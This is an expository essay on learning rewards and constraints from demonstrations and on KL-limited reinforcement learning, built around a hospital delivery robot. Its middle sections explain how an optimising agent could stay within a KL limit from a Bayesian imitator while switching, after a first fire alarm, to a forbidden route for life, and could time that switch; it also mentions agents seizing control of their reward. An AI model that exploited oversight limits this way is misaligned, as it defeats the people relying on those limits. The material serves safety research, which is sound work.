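The degenerate pairs are simple because each is little more than a copy of the courier's policy. Take any compatible pair (p, R). A short program can run the planner on the reward function and so produce π, which means that K(π) is at most K(p, R) + a, for some small constant a. In the other direction, a short program can turn π into any of the degenerate pairs. To build the greedy one, for instance, it needs a loop that looks for the highest reward and an instruction to return 1 when an action matches π. So the complexity of a degenerate pair is at most K(π) + b, for another small constant b. Together these give

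K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

for every compatible pair, including the simplest. If the courier's policy takes 300 bits and both constants are 10, no compatible pair is shorter than 290 bits, and no degenerate pair is longer than 310.

Given this result, the intended pair could still be just as short as the degenerate pairs, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer. It has to specify where the courier falls short of the goal and by how much, and human mistakes have a lot of detail. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner for these people would have to include the sizes of such effects. The degenerate pairs need none of this detail, because the greedy courier makes no mistakes and the anti-greedy one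 makes the worst choice at every step.

People also disagree, between and within cultures, about which behaviour is irrational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that choosing one pair as reasonable requires information that the policy does not contain. They add that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple way to derive preferences from behaviour without finding one.

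These arguments make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it. The shortest program for the courier's policy might store a goal and a way of pursuing it, in which case the intended pair could be among the shortest. The constants also matter more than they seem to, because a gap of 20 bits corresponds to odds of about a million to one. In the example above, the inequality would allow an agent to strongly favour a 290-bit intended pair over a 310-bit degenerate one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a related weakness, which is that in a contrived programming language the intended pair could have a one-bit name and every other pair a very long one. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

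The argument is stronger for the reversed version of the intended pair. The reversed pair differs from the original by two minus signs, so in any ordinary language the two have nearly the same length, however complicated the courier is. The agent therefore has almost no reason, on grounds of simplicity, to prefer the courier's goal to its opposite.

### What a wrong reward could cost

The regret of a policy under a reward function R is the highest expected total reward that any policy can achieve under R, minus the expected total reward of this policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that for every policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

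The reason is that every reward function R has a negative, −R. Suppose that under R the best policy earns 100 points, the worst earns −100, and the robot's policy earns 60. The robot's regret under R is 100 − 60 = 40. Under −R, the best policy also earns 100 but the robot earns −60, so the robot's regret is 160. For any policy, the two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst policies, here 200, so at least one of them is 100 or more. A policy that earns zero has a regret of 100 under both reward functions, which is the lowest worst-case regret possible.

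This is a worst case over all reward functions, including those on which the courier wanted the samples to arrive late. A hospital manager would rule those out using knowledge about people, which a robot with only the log and a preference for short programs lacks.

Dewey's agent might not be cautious in this situation either. If it considers only R and −R and gives them equal weight, every action has an expected utility of zero, so it has no reason to prefer any action. If the program for R is one bit shorter, the weights become two thirds and one third, and the expected utility of every history is a third of what R assigns to it. Dividing all values by three does not change their order, so the agent acts as if it were certain of R. If the program for −R were one bit shorter instead, the agent would act as if it were certain of −R.

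### Constraints that cost the demonstrator something

The agent can learn much more if it knows the courier's goal and only has to learn the constraints. Researchers call this inverse constrained reinforcement learning. In the usual procedure, as Liu and colleagues describe it, the agent computes the best route under the constraints it has inferred so far, compares it with the demonstrations, and forbids a place that its own route uses but the demonstrator avoids. It repeats this until its routes match the demonstrator's. Liu and colleagues say these algorithms normally take the reward as known because many combinations of rewards and constraints would otherwise explain the same demonstrations.

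Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a version of this idea that many later methods extend. It assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational, which means that better routes are more likely but worse ones still occur. Under a set of constraints C, an allowed route with total reward r has probability

e^r / Z(C),

where Z(C) is the sum of e^r over all allowed routes. Forbidden routes have probability zero. The agent looks for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. Forbidding a route that the demonstrator never took makes Z(C) smaller and so raises the probability of all the routes that the demonstrator did take. The effect is large only if the forbidden route was attractive.

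Suppose the courier loses one point for each minute of walking. Doors 1 to 4 are equally quick, door 7 would save 1.4 minutes, door 9 would take nine minutes longer, and the other doors lead nowhere useful. If doors 1 to 4 each have a weight of 1, door 7 has a weight of e^1.4, or about 4, and door 9 has a weight of e^-9, or about 0.0001. Each of doors 1 to 4 then has a probability of about one in eight with no constraints, and about one in four if door 7 is forbidden. Each trip through one of these four doors therefore about doubles the odds in favour of a ban on door 7, and 1,000 such trips give overwhelming evidence for it. Once door 7 is banned, also banning door 9 makes the entire log only about 3% more probable, because the courier would hardly ever use that door anyway.

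If the agent only maximises this probability, it will forbid everything that the courier never did. Scobee and Sastry instead start from an empty set and repeatedly add the constraint that raises the probability most, a method that *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* also describes. According to Liu and colleagues, a penalty on the size of the set keeps out constraints that explain little. Program length in a universal prior has a similar effect. With such a penalty, door 9 stays permitted by default, although the log contains almost no evidence either way. The penalty also excludes the rule that door 2 must stay shut during a fire, because adding it does not raise the probability of a log without alarms.

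Later methods relax some of the assumptions. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the approach to actions with uncertain results, and also estimates how much risk the demonstrator accepts. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the approach to continuous movements. Liu and colleagues explain that it uses a neural network to estimate whether each action is allowed. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) instead approximates a continuous system by a table of states, and tests this on a simulated pendulum. None of these changes helps identify a rule that never affected the demonstrator's choices.

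Constraints can be recovered exactly in special cases. Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, study constraints with straight boundaries, such as a taped line on a floor that the demonstrator must not cross. Two different points where the demonstrator's path touches the line determine it, and boundaries in more dimensions require correspondingly more points. However, the agent must already know how many lines there are and which points of the path lie on them. Papadimitriou and Li call these strong assumptions and offer an approximate method for when they fail. A line that the path never touches cannot be recovered from points of contact.

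### Rewards that fit only one building

One can also take the constraints as known and infer the reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a reward learned this way still leads to the right behaviour after the environment or constraints change.

Their simplest example has one situation and two actions. Suppose a courier can take the stairs or a lift, and hospital rules allow the lift on at most three trips in four. The lift is worth two points more than the stairs. A noisily rational courier would take it on 88% of trips without the limit, but the limit reduces this to 75%. An observer who knows the limit and sees 75% can conclude only that the lift is worth at least ln 3 (about 1.1) points more than the stairs, because any larger advantage would produce the same behaviour. If the hospital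 removes the limit, the courier would take the lift on 75% of trips if its advantage is 1.1 points, 88% if it is the true two points, and more than 99% if it is five.

The example also shows that a penalty can closely match the effect of a constraint. A courier with no limit who values the lift at two points but incurs a penalty of 0.9 for using it would also choose it on 75% of trips. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that such a penalty exists quite generally for limits on average cost, provided that the demonstrator has a unique best policy, which noisy rationality guarantees. An observer who knows nothing about the limit would therefore find a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly. But the right penalty depends on the environment and the limit, so a penalty that fits one case is generally wrong once either changes.

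Rewards can fail to carry over even without constraints. Suppose the agent's reward table adds ten points for leaving ward A by any exit and deducts nine for going through door 1, which leads from the corridor into ward A. If each step's delay reduces a reward by a tenth, the bonus is worth nine points when the courier chooses door 1, so the two changes cancel and the best behaviour from the corridor under this table is the same as before. Now suppose the hospital rebuilds the corridor so that door 1 leads to ward B. The nine-point deduction remains but the bonus no longer follows, so a robot with this table will avoid door 1 for no good reason.

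Researchers call such changes potential shaping. For a noisily rational demonstrator without constraints, perfect knowledge of the policy identifies the reward up to potential shaping. Constraints that actually limit the demonstrator add further uncertainty, as with the lift. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that knowing the reward up to potential shaping does not guarantee that it transfers to a changed environment or changed limits. Under their assumptions, the rewards that fit the demonstrator must all equal the true reward plus a constant if they are to lead to the same behaviour for every small change to the environment and every change to the limits. This condition always fails if the agent considers every possible reward function and there is more than one state.

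Behaviour can determine the reward if the set of candidate rewards is narrow enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe rewards as weighted sums of known features and give a test for whether only one such reward fits the behaviour. They tried this in a simulated grid of 36 cells with two restricted areas, using the demonstrator's exact behaviour rather than a sample. With rewards only on the 20 edge cells, their method recovered the reward almost perfectly, and its policy lost less than a trillionth of a point when they removed the restrictions. With rewards allowed on all 36 cells, the features failed the test and the loss was about 0.002. A method that ignored the restrictions, and so attributed their effects to the reward, lost 0.01 while the restrictions were in place and 0.59 after they were removed.

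For ordinary imitation, where the environment and constraints stay the same, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that enough demonstrations yield a policy close to the demonstrator's in value. With 36 features whose absolute values are at most one, and weights whose absolute values sum to at most one, their bound implies that about 23,000 demonstrations suffice to keep the shortfall in value to at most 0.1 with 95% probability. By contrast, no number of demonstrations from one environment gives a similar guarantee for all nearby environments unless the set of candidate rewards is narrow enough.

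### What could settle the question

Most methods for inferring rewards assume a planner in advance, usually noisy rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this explains human behaviour on several data sets better than perfect rationality does, but they object that human mistakes are systematic, not random. The objection applies to constraints too. Suppose that door 7 is permitted and quick, but the courier never learned where it leads. Under the noisily rational model, each trip still doubles the odds of a ban, so more data makes the error worse. After 1,000 trips, the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to a rule that doesn't exist.

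Some researchers have therefore built models that include particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred those biases together with the preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in this. They call beliefs about planners or rewards that cannot be learned from observation alone "normative assumptions", and they argue that humans must share some, because people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is making a mistake. A small set of these assumptions might be enough for an agent to learn the rest from data, but their theorem does not establish which ones or how many bits it would take to write them down.

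Demonstrations in several environments can also help. An observer of the lift who also sees the same courier in a building without a limit can infer the true advantage of two points from the figure of 88%. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing optimal behaviour under all possible layouts would remove the ambiguity about rewards, apart from harmless changes of scale. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also suggest learning from several demonstrators who face different environments and constraints. For the delivery robot, a log from a fire drill would be more informative than another thousand ordinary trips. But the demonstrator must be close to optimal, or make mistakes that the agent already understands. Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs fit a courier's behaviour in any number of buildings, because the policy they copy can include what the courier would do in each.

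One could also ask the courier. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses agents that learn values from labelled examples and the open problems with this approach. A label such as "door 7: forbidden" supplies information that the log lacks. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, however, a statement is one more action, and a planner that lies or misunderstands the question could produce it from any reward. They also cite evidence that people's judgements about their own values change with the order of the questions. So the agent has to assume that the courier's statements are mostly true, which is a much weaker assumption than a complete model of human error and fits Dewey's requirement that the designers specify what counts as evidence. Even then, a label covers only the cases its author had in mind, and someone who marks door 7 as forbidden may not have been thinking about fires.

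The last option is to predict the courier's actions without inferring rewards or constraints. The guarantees for Bayesian imitators need no planner, and all compatible pairs make the same predictions, so the imitator need not choose between them. Papadimitriou and Li object that an imitated policy applies only to the task in the demonstrations and may not suit an agent that moves differently. Predicting that the courier would use door 3 does not help a robot too wide to fit through it. Liu and colleagues add that small errors can accumulate, because one wrong turn takes the robot to a place where the courier never had to choose a door.

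## The case that an optimising agent exploits what the record leaves open

A robot that only imitates the courier will never look for better routes. The hospital could instead reward it for quick deliveries, on the condition that it stays close to what the courier would do. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn a high numerical reward, often includes a condition like this. The developers of ChatGPT, for example, kept their model close to an earlier one that only predicted text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the condition becomes unreliable when the agent stays close to a Bayesian imitator of a trusted person rather than to the person. Hutter, who proved that such an imitator's total error is limited, co-wrote the paper, which later appeared at a conference as Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025).

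### A reward and a limit

Suppose the robot earns a point for each sample that reaches the laboratory within ten minutes. The quickest route goes through door 7, which the courier never uses, and crosses an isolation ward. The reward does not depend on infections, so the highest-scoring policy uses door 7 on every trip.

The hospital limits the robot's KL divergence from a second policy β, which is meant to represent the courier. For a given series of observations, the KL divergence of the robot's policy π from β is

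KL(π‖β) = the sum of π(a) · ln(π(a)/β(a)) over all sequences of actions a.

This is the average evidence an onlooker would gather, while the robot follows π, that the actions came from π and not from β. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. Cohen and colleagues use the series of observations that makes the sum largest and count all actions until the end of the agent's life.

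If β gives door 7 a probability of one in a thousand and the robot is certain to use it, the robot's divergence from β is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If β gives it a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite, so no finite limit allows the robot to use door 7 at all. The limit protects less well against outcomes that are merely rare. A robot with a limit of 1 nat can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion outcome to about 6%, and a limit of 20.7 nats is enough to make it certain.

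### Close to the imitator, far from the courier

KL divergence depends on the order of the two policies. The hospital wants KL(robot‖courier) to be small, but calculating it requires the courier's probabilities for whatever the robot does. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) likewise notes that a learner without access to the expert's policy cannot calculate KL(learner‖expert), but can use demonstrations to evaluate KL(expert‖learner).

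The log therefore makes KL(courier‖imitator) small, as dominance guarantees. The limit on the robot makes KL(robot‖imitator) small. Neither of these limits KL(robot‖courier), as Cohen and colleagues show with a very small example (their Proposition 1).

Suppose the courier never uses door 7 and the imitator gives it a probability of 1% on the next trip. The courier's divergence from the imitator is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A robot that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the courier is infinite, because the robot uses door 7 with a probability of 1% and the courier never does. The same is true for any probability above zero. An imitator with a universal prior gives some probability to everything a computable courier might do, so a limit on divergence from the imitator never rules out any of those actions completely.

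### How the switch works

Theorem 1 gives an upper limit on what it costs the agent to abandon the demonstrator's behaviour. Let E be an unprecedented event that happens for the first time after the history x, and let ξ be the Bayesian imitator. Let U be the utility function, which here just adds up the rewards. For any target score v below the best that the agent can expect from that point on, there is a policy π with an expected score above v and

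KL(π‖ξ) ≤ Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(x)) + d.

The constant d is the length of some general-purpose code and does not depend on the event, the reward or how long the agent will keep acting.

The proof starts with a program that searches for a policy with an expected score above v and must detect when it has found one. The agent's expected score is a ratio of two quantities that no program can compute exactly, but a program can find better and better lower bounds for the score multiplied by ξ(x). If the program also contains the number v·ξ(x), it can stop as soon as a lower bound exceeds that number. Including this number accounts for the third term of Δ.

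For any hypothesis ν about the courier, we can write a new program that checks whether E has happened. If E has not happened, the program runs the program for ν. Otherwise, it runs the search and follows the policy π that the search finds. The new program describes a switching hypothesis, which agrees with ν on the whole record and departs from it after the trigger E. The new program is at most Δ bits longer than the program for ν, so the switching hypothesis has at least 2^-Δ times the prior weight of ν.

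As with the rule that lapses when an alarm rings, even a long record does not change the ratio of the two weights, because E does not happen in it. Every hypothesis has such a switching partner, and the weights of all the hypotheses add up to one, so the partners together hold at least 2^-Δ of the total weight when E happens. The partners all predict that the courier will now follow π, so the imitator gives any sequence of later actions at least 2^-Δ times the probability that π gives it. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most 2^Δ, and the divergence is at most Δ bits, or Δ · ln 2 nats.

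In the 2024 version, the theorem divides Δ by log 2, but the formula above multiplies by it. The two limits agree when the logarithms are base 2, but with natural logarithms, division gives a looser limit than the proof supports, for example 43.3 nats instead of 20.8 when Δ is 30.

### The first fire alarm

The robot's observations include whether an alarm is ringing, so a few bits can describe the event "an alarm has rung". The policy "always use door 7" is also short. A program that contains this policy directly doesn't need the search, and the rest of the proof works as before. If the switch from the courier's behaviour to door 7 adds 30 bits in all, the robot can use door 7 from the first alarm until the end of its working life for a total of at most 20.8 nats.

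A million forbidden trips carry no greater penalty than a few, because the imitator treats the robot's trips as further trips by the courier and learns from them. Suppose the switching hypotheses hold 2^-30 of the weight when the alarm rings, and all the other hypotheses give door 7 a probability of one in a thousand on each trip.

| Trips through door 7 since the alarm | Total cost in nats | Total cost without the switching hypotheses |
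|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 2 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| 4 | 20.8 | 27.6 |
| 100 | 20.8 | 691 |
| 10,000 | 20.8 | 69,078 |

By the fourth trip, the imitator is almost certain that the courier has switched to door 7 for good, so further trips through it incur almost no penalty, even after the alarm stops. Door 7 may well be the right exit during the fire, but the robot keeps using it on ordinary days and carries samples through the isolation ward.

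Averaged over 10,000 trips, the divergence is about 0.002 nats per trip, which looks like almost perfect imitation. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider the total divergence rather than the divergence per action.

A robot that only sampled its actions from the imitator would be much safer, because it would follow the switching hypotheses with a probability of about one in a billion. The danger comes from adding an optimiser, which searches for whatever scores well and can use its whole allowance to make that one-in-a-billion possibility certain.

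The robot can also save its allowance for the right moment. The total divergence over a lifetime is the divergence up to some date plus the expected divergence after it, so a robot that copies the imitator exactly until the first alarm still has its full allowance when the alarm rings. If alarms ring on one trip in 2,000 and the robot makes 50 trips a day, it waits about 40 days on average and loses little reward by waiting if it will work for years.

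A lower limit reduces the risk without removing it. For example, the robot could make a single random choice when the alarm rings and switch permanently to door 7 with probability q. This uses at most 20.8q nats of the limit, so a limit of 2 nats would still allow a nearly 10% chance of a permanent switch.

### Why a longer record hardly helps

A longer record makes the imitator a better model of the courier, but this does not by itself show that the hospital can safely relax the limit, because the length of the record does not appear in Theorem 1. A longer record matters mainly because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened before. After the first alarm, the first power cut and the first snowfall, the events still to come take more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest one in their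 second month.

Their Proposition 2 states that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. Counting trips is enough to prove this. The event "trip number T has arrived" is unprecedented when it happens, and its complexity is K(T) plus a constant. The simplest unprecedented event after trip t is therefore at most a constant number of bits more complex than the simplest trip number from t onwards, whose complexity m(t) grows more slowly than any such function.

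The simplest date may be so far off that the robot will no longer be working by then, and Proposition 2 does not rule this out. Powers of two avoid such a long wait, because the next one is never further away than the record is long. After 1,000 trips the next power of two is 2^10, and after a million it is 2^20. Describing the exponent takes about two more bits in the second case, so by this measure a record a thousand times as long adds only about two bits (1.4 nats) to the description of the switch.

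An event is usually a simpler trigger than a date. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) measures the novelty of a moment by the length of the shortest program that reads the history as it unfolds and halts at exactly that moment. If the first alarm rings on trip 1,437, a program that waits for an alarm is shorter than one that contains the number. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars as a practical parallel, since developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous amounts of data. The parallel supports the claim that new situations keep arising, but not the claim that a predictor will give much weight to a simple switch when they do.

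### Total variation distance

Other measures of distance can do worse. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. Suppose the hospital knew the courier's policy perfectly and required the robot to stay within a total variation distance of 0.05 of it. The robot could then toss a biased coin on its first day and, with 95% probability, follow the courier's policy for life or, with 5% probability, use door 7 for life.

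A limit on KL divergence from the courier would forbid the agent from using door 7, because the courier never uses it. Total variation distance increases by the same amount whether the agent moves 5% of the probability to door 7 or to door 3. An agent under a total variation limit therefore scores highest by moving probability to the best-scoring actions, including ones the courier would never take. Theorem 2 states that only the actions with the highest expected score become more probable than under the original policy. If the agent had moved some probability to a worse action, it could have scored higher by moving it to the best one instead, without increasing the distance.

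KL divergence is thus the better measure for comparisons with the courier, but it loses much of this advantage in comparisons with a Bayesian imitator, because the imitator gives every computable policy some probability.

### Does a high score have to be bad?

Theorem 1 concerns policies with near-maximal scores, but it does not show that they do harm. If the hospital subtracted enough points for every trip through the isolation ward, the highest-scoring policy would avoid door 7, and a loose limit would do no harm in that case.

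Cohen and colleagues reply that rewards are rarely that complete. They cite a 2020 result by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that, when resources are limited, maximising a score that omits some of what people care about can lead to outcomes that are arbitrarily bad once everything they care about is counted. They also cite work by Alex Turner and colleagues in which policies that maximise reward tend to seek power. Their main concern is an agent that takes control of its own reward, permanently sets it to the maximum and stops anyone from interfering. The utility function "add up the rewards" has a very short program, so the theorem applies fully to this agent. Cohen and colleagues state that the argument also assumes that unsafe strategies of this kind are the only way to secure near-maximal reward permanently, and that the agent is clever enough to find them.

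The score in the theorem is also the one the agent expects under its own mixture of hypotheses about the environment. In a fire, the robot's model of the building is as untested as its model of the courier. If the robot doesn't know where door 7 leads, the policy it expects to score best may not actually score best. This makes the robot's behaviour less predictable, though not necessarily safer.

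### How many bits does the switch take?

The third term of Δ, K(v·ξ(x)), could be large, because the probability of a long record is usually a number with a long description. Cohen and colleagues answer that v can be any number below the best expected score, so one can choose it to make the product simple. Suppose ξ(x) is about 2^-2200. An exact power of two of that size takes about 18 bits to describe, and seven more bits are enough to bring v within 1% of any target, so the term is about 25 bits. A record a thousand times as long would add about 12 bits, so the limit can depend slightly on the length of the record after all.

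The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional instructions. Cohen and colleagues call it small, but in an ordinary programming language such code could easily take hundreds of bits. If the whole switch took 300 bits, a limit of 20.8 nats would no longer allow it with certainty, but would still allow it with a probability of at least 10%, by the same calculation as for the random choice.

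A more basic doubt is whether a practical imitator could run the search for a high-scoring policy. A universal prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so "find the policy with the highest score" counts as simple even if running it would take longer than the age of the universe. A practical imitator cannot consider hypotheses that take so long to run. It could still give weight to a simple policy like "always use door 7", but a complicated plan for taking control of the reward might not count as simple for it. Cohen and colleagues found that a language model under a KL limit drifted into simple behaviour, but they acknowledge that this did not test whether high-scoring policies are simple in general.

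### Would an agent find the switch?

Theorem 1 shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, but not that training produces it. Cohen and colleagues prove that some ideal optimisers, given more and more computing time, approach the highest expected score that the limit allows. Once the limit is at least Δ · ln 2 nats, that score is at least as high as the switching policy's. If every policy with a near-maximal score causes harm, such an agent causes harm, whether or not it uses this particular switch.

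A real robot might never get that far. If it learned by trial and error, it would have to stumble on the switch during training, whereas a robot that plans ahead could work it out before the first alarm. Cohen and colleagues wrote that the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly. They defend using an ideal agent by arguing that Solomonoff's method is an extremely careful and open-minded form of reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone building increasingly careful systems. This leaves open how capable an agent must be before the problem appears.

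### Replies

Commenters on *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong questioned the aim as well as the method. One objected that staying close to human behaviour works only until people want an AI to do something they could not do themselves. Another doubted that imitation is more limited than reward in new situations, since an agent that can generalise from past rewards can probably generalise from normal behaviour too. A third disagreed, because people can recognise a won game of chess or a cure for malaria as good without being able to imagine the steps that led to it. This last argument favours using reward for the courier's robot on ordinary deliveries, where the hospital can check the result. It helps less in a fire, where the reward may omit what matters.

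Another proposal was to apply the KL penalty at several scales, so that a summary of the agent's behaviour would have to look normal as well as each step. A summary such as "the robot used door 7 all year" looks abnormal, but summarising two policies' behaviour in the same way can never increase the KL divergence between them. If the KL divergence between the robot's full behaviour and the imitator's is 20.8 nats, the divergence between their summaries is at most 20.8 nats too. The proposal would therefore need a stricter limit for summaries, or a separate model of what normal summaries look like. The commenter expected a penalty relative to the true human policy to work at every scale automatically, but nobody has that policy.

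A comment on another LessWrong post, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, gives a similar intuition about language models. The commenter thinks the penalty keeps a model's sentences natural but does little to restrain its long-term plans, so the model could write fluent paragraphs that lead to an outrageous way of gaming its reward. The commenter offers no experiment, but the example of the courier's robot shows how this could happen, because after four trips the imitator does not rate a fifth as unlikely.

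Cohen and colleagues accept that any limit that prevents radically inhuman behaviour may also hold back an agent that could outperform people. They would keep the KL limit but replace the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one that asks for help when it is unsure what the demonstrator would do. One LessWrong commenter wondered what such an imitator would ask when the best way to a good result involves steps no human would take.

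## The case for agents that defer when the record gives no precedent

When the first alarm rings, the robot could stop and let the courier choose the door. It would only have to detect that its record contains no precedent, which is easier than working out the right exit. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and several co-authors have designed agents around this idea. Each agent can defer to a mentor, a trusted policy that then chooses the action. The mentor can be a human, such as the courier, or another program.

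An agent that averages over its hypotheses is barely influenced by one with a weight of one in a billion. A pessimistic agent gives such hypotheses more influence, either by acting on the worst case among its plausible hypotheses or by treating the possible loss from novelty as so great that even a tiny chance of that loss matters.

### The worst case among plausible worlds

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that seeks reward but allows for errors in its knowledge of the world. It has a set of world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow from its actions, and a set of mentor-models, which predict what a mentor would do. Before each action, it ranks the world-models by posterior weight and selects them in order, starting with the most probable, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β of the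 total. It then finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any of the selected models and prefers the policy for which this minimum is highest. That highest minimum is the agent's pessimistic value.

To decide whether to call the mentor, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their weights, and calculates how much reward this mentor would earn in this world. It calls the real mentor if that reward exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, which lets it learn from a mentor who may know a better way to act. It also calls the mentor whenever the pessimistic value is zero. Rewards lie between zero and one, and Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards always stay above some positive number, so permanent zero reward occurs only in the agent's hypotheses.

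The safety argument uses a switching hypothesis like the one that let a reward-seeking robot exploit a Bayesian imitator, but here the hypothesis makes the agent cautious. Let μ be the true world and E an event that a program can recognise. Let μ_E be the world that behaves like μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Until E happens, both worlds make the same predictions, so the weight of μ_E stays at a fixed fraction c_E of the weight of μ. If μ_E is among the worlds that the agent considers, any action that triggers E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent will choose another action or, if every action has a value of zero, call the mentor.

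The worlds outside the agent's set share a weight of less than 1−β, so μ_E must be inside if its own weight is more than 1−β. The weight of the true world can fall when the evidence happens to be misleading, but the chance that it ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Combining these facts gives

P(the agent is never the first to trigger E) ≥ 1 − (1−β)/(c_E · w(μ)).

At the first alarm, the event "an alarm is ringing" happens whichever door the robot takes, so every option has a pessimistic value of zero and the courier takes over. If the courier leaves through door 7, this sets a precedent for the event "door 7 opens" but not for "door 7 opens while no alarm is ringing". So if β is close enough to one, the robot stays out of the isolation ward on ordinary days, unlike the robot with a KL limit, which kept using door 7 after the alarm had stopped.

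Nobody has to write down the event for the theorem to apply. Cohen and Hutter apply it to "an action that the mentor would never take" and conclude that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never takes one, provided that a program can recognise such actions within certain limits on time and memory. The robot therefore avoids door 7 whether the courier avoids it because of a ban or a dislike. It also avoids harmless doors that the courier merely had no reason to use.

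The mentor does not need to recognise dangerous actions, as a supervisor with a veto would. It only needs to avoid taking them.

In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as its mentor would, and the probability of a call falls to zero. Cohen and Hutter prove both results only as limits, without saying how long they take. They also show that the agent need not resemble its mentor in other respects. Suppose the courier tosses a fair coin to choose between doors 1 and 3, and door 3 earns twice the reward. Both doors have plenty of precedents, so the robot is free to prefer door 3, and it will use that door on more than half of its trips, however close β is to one.

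### The lowest probability for each door

An agent can also be pessimistic about the courier it imitates. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe an imitator that seeks no reward and asks for help when its hypotheses about the demonstrator disagree. Earlier theory mostly covered imitators that could start afresh after each attempt, but this imitator, like a hospital robot, cannot.

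The imitator ranks its hypotheses by posterior weight. A hypothesis belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. For each action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns it, and takes the action with that probability. If the hypotheses in the top set assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than one, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

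On an ordinary day, every hypothesis in the table gives each of doors 1 to 4 a probability of 1/4, so the robot never asks. During the first alarm, its behaviour depends on which hypotheses are in the top set.

| The courier during an alarm | Door 1 | Door 2 | Door 3 | Door 4 | Door 7 | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses doors 1 to 4 as usual | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | |
| Avoids door 2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | |
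| Uses only door 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Minimum of the first two | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Minimum of all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This imitator updates its weights only when the demonstrator chooses the action, so the robot's own use of door 7 does not count as evidence that the courier has switched to that door.

If α is less than δ · w(truth), where w(truth) is the prior weight of the courier's actual policy, that policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1−δ. While it is in the set, the minimum probability the set assigns to an action can't exceed the courier's true probability of choosing it. The robot then chooses each action no more often than the courier would in the same situation, so it never chooses an action the courier would never choose.

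A robot that always asked would satisfy all of this, so the number of questions matters. If θ_t is the probability of asking at step t, and there are |A| possible actions, then

the expected sum of θ_t³ over all steps ≤ |A| · α^-3 · (24/w(truth) + 12).

Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking falls to zero, though the robot may still ask infinitely often. For instance, a probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy a bound of this kind and lead to about 62 questions in the first 1,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

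Cohen, Hutter and Nanda tested the imitator on a fictional travel agency that recommends restaurants to three clients. The demonstrator randomly chooses which of four features each restaurant should have, with probabilities that depend on the client. A client who notices that the recommendations no longer follow the right pattern quits. The imitator considered about half a million possible demonstrators, with α set to 10^-14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients need a recommendation on three steps in eight, so the demonstrator had to make about 4% of the recommendations.

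If all the possible demonstrators start with equal weight, the formula gives a limit of about 2 × 10^50 for this case, which is almost useless for estimating how often the imitator will ask. The paper leaves open whether a better limit exists. The trial is more encouraging, but it did not include anything like a first fire alarm. The same three clients kept returning with unchanged tastes, and the true demonstrator was always among the hypotheses.

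### Why a KL limit works with this imitator

Cohen and colleagues would base the KL limit on this imitator instead of the Bayesian one. While the truth is in the top set, it gives each action at most the probability that the courier does. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the robot's probability divided by the other policy's, and a smaller divisor makes the logarithm larger, so

KL(robot‖courier) ≤ KL(robot‖pessimistic imitator).

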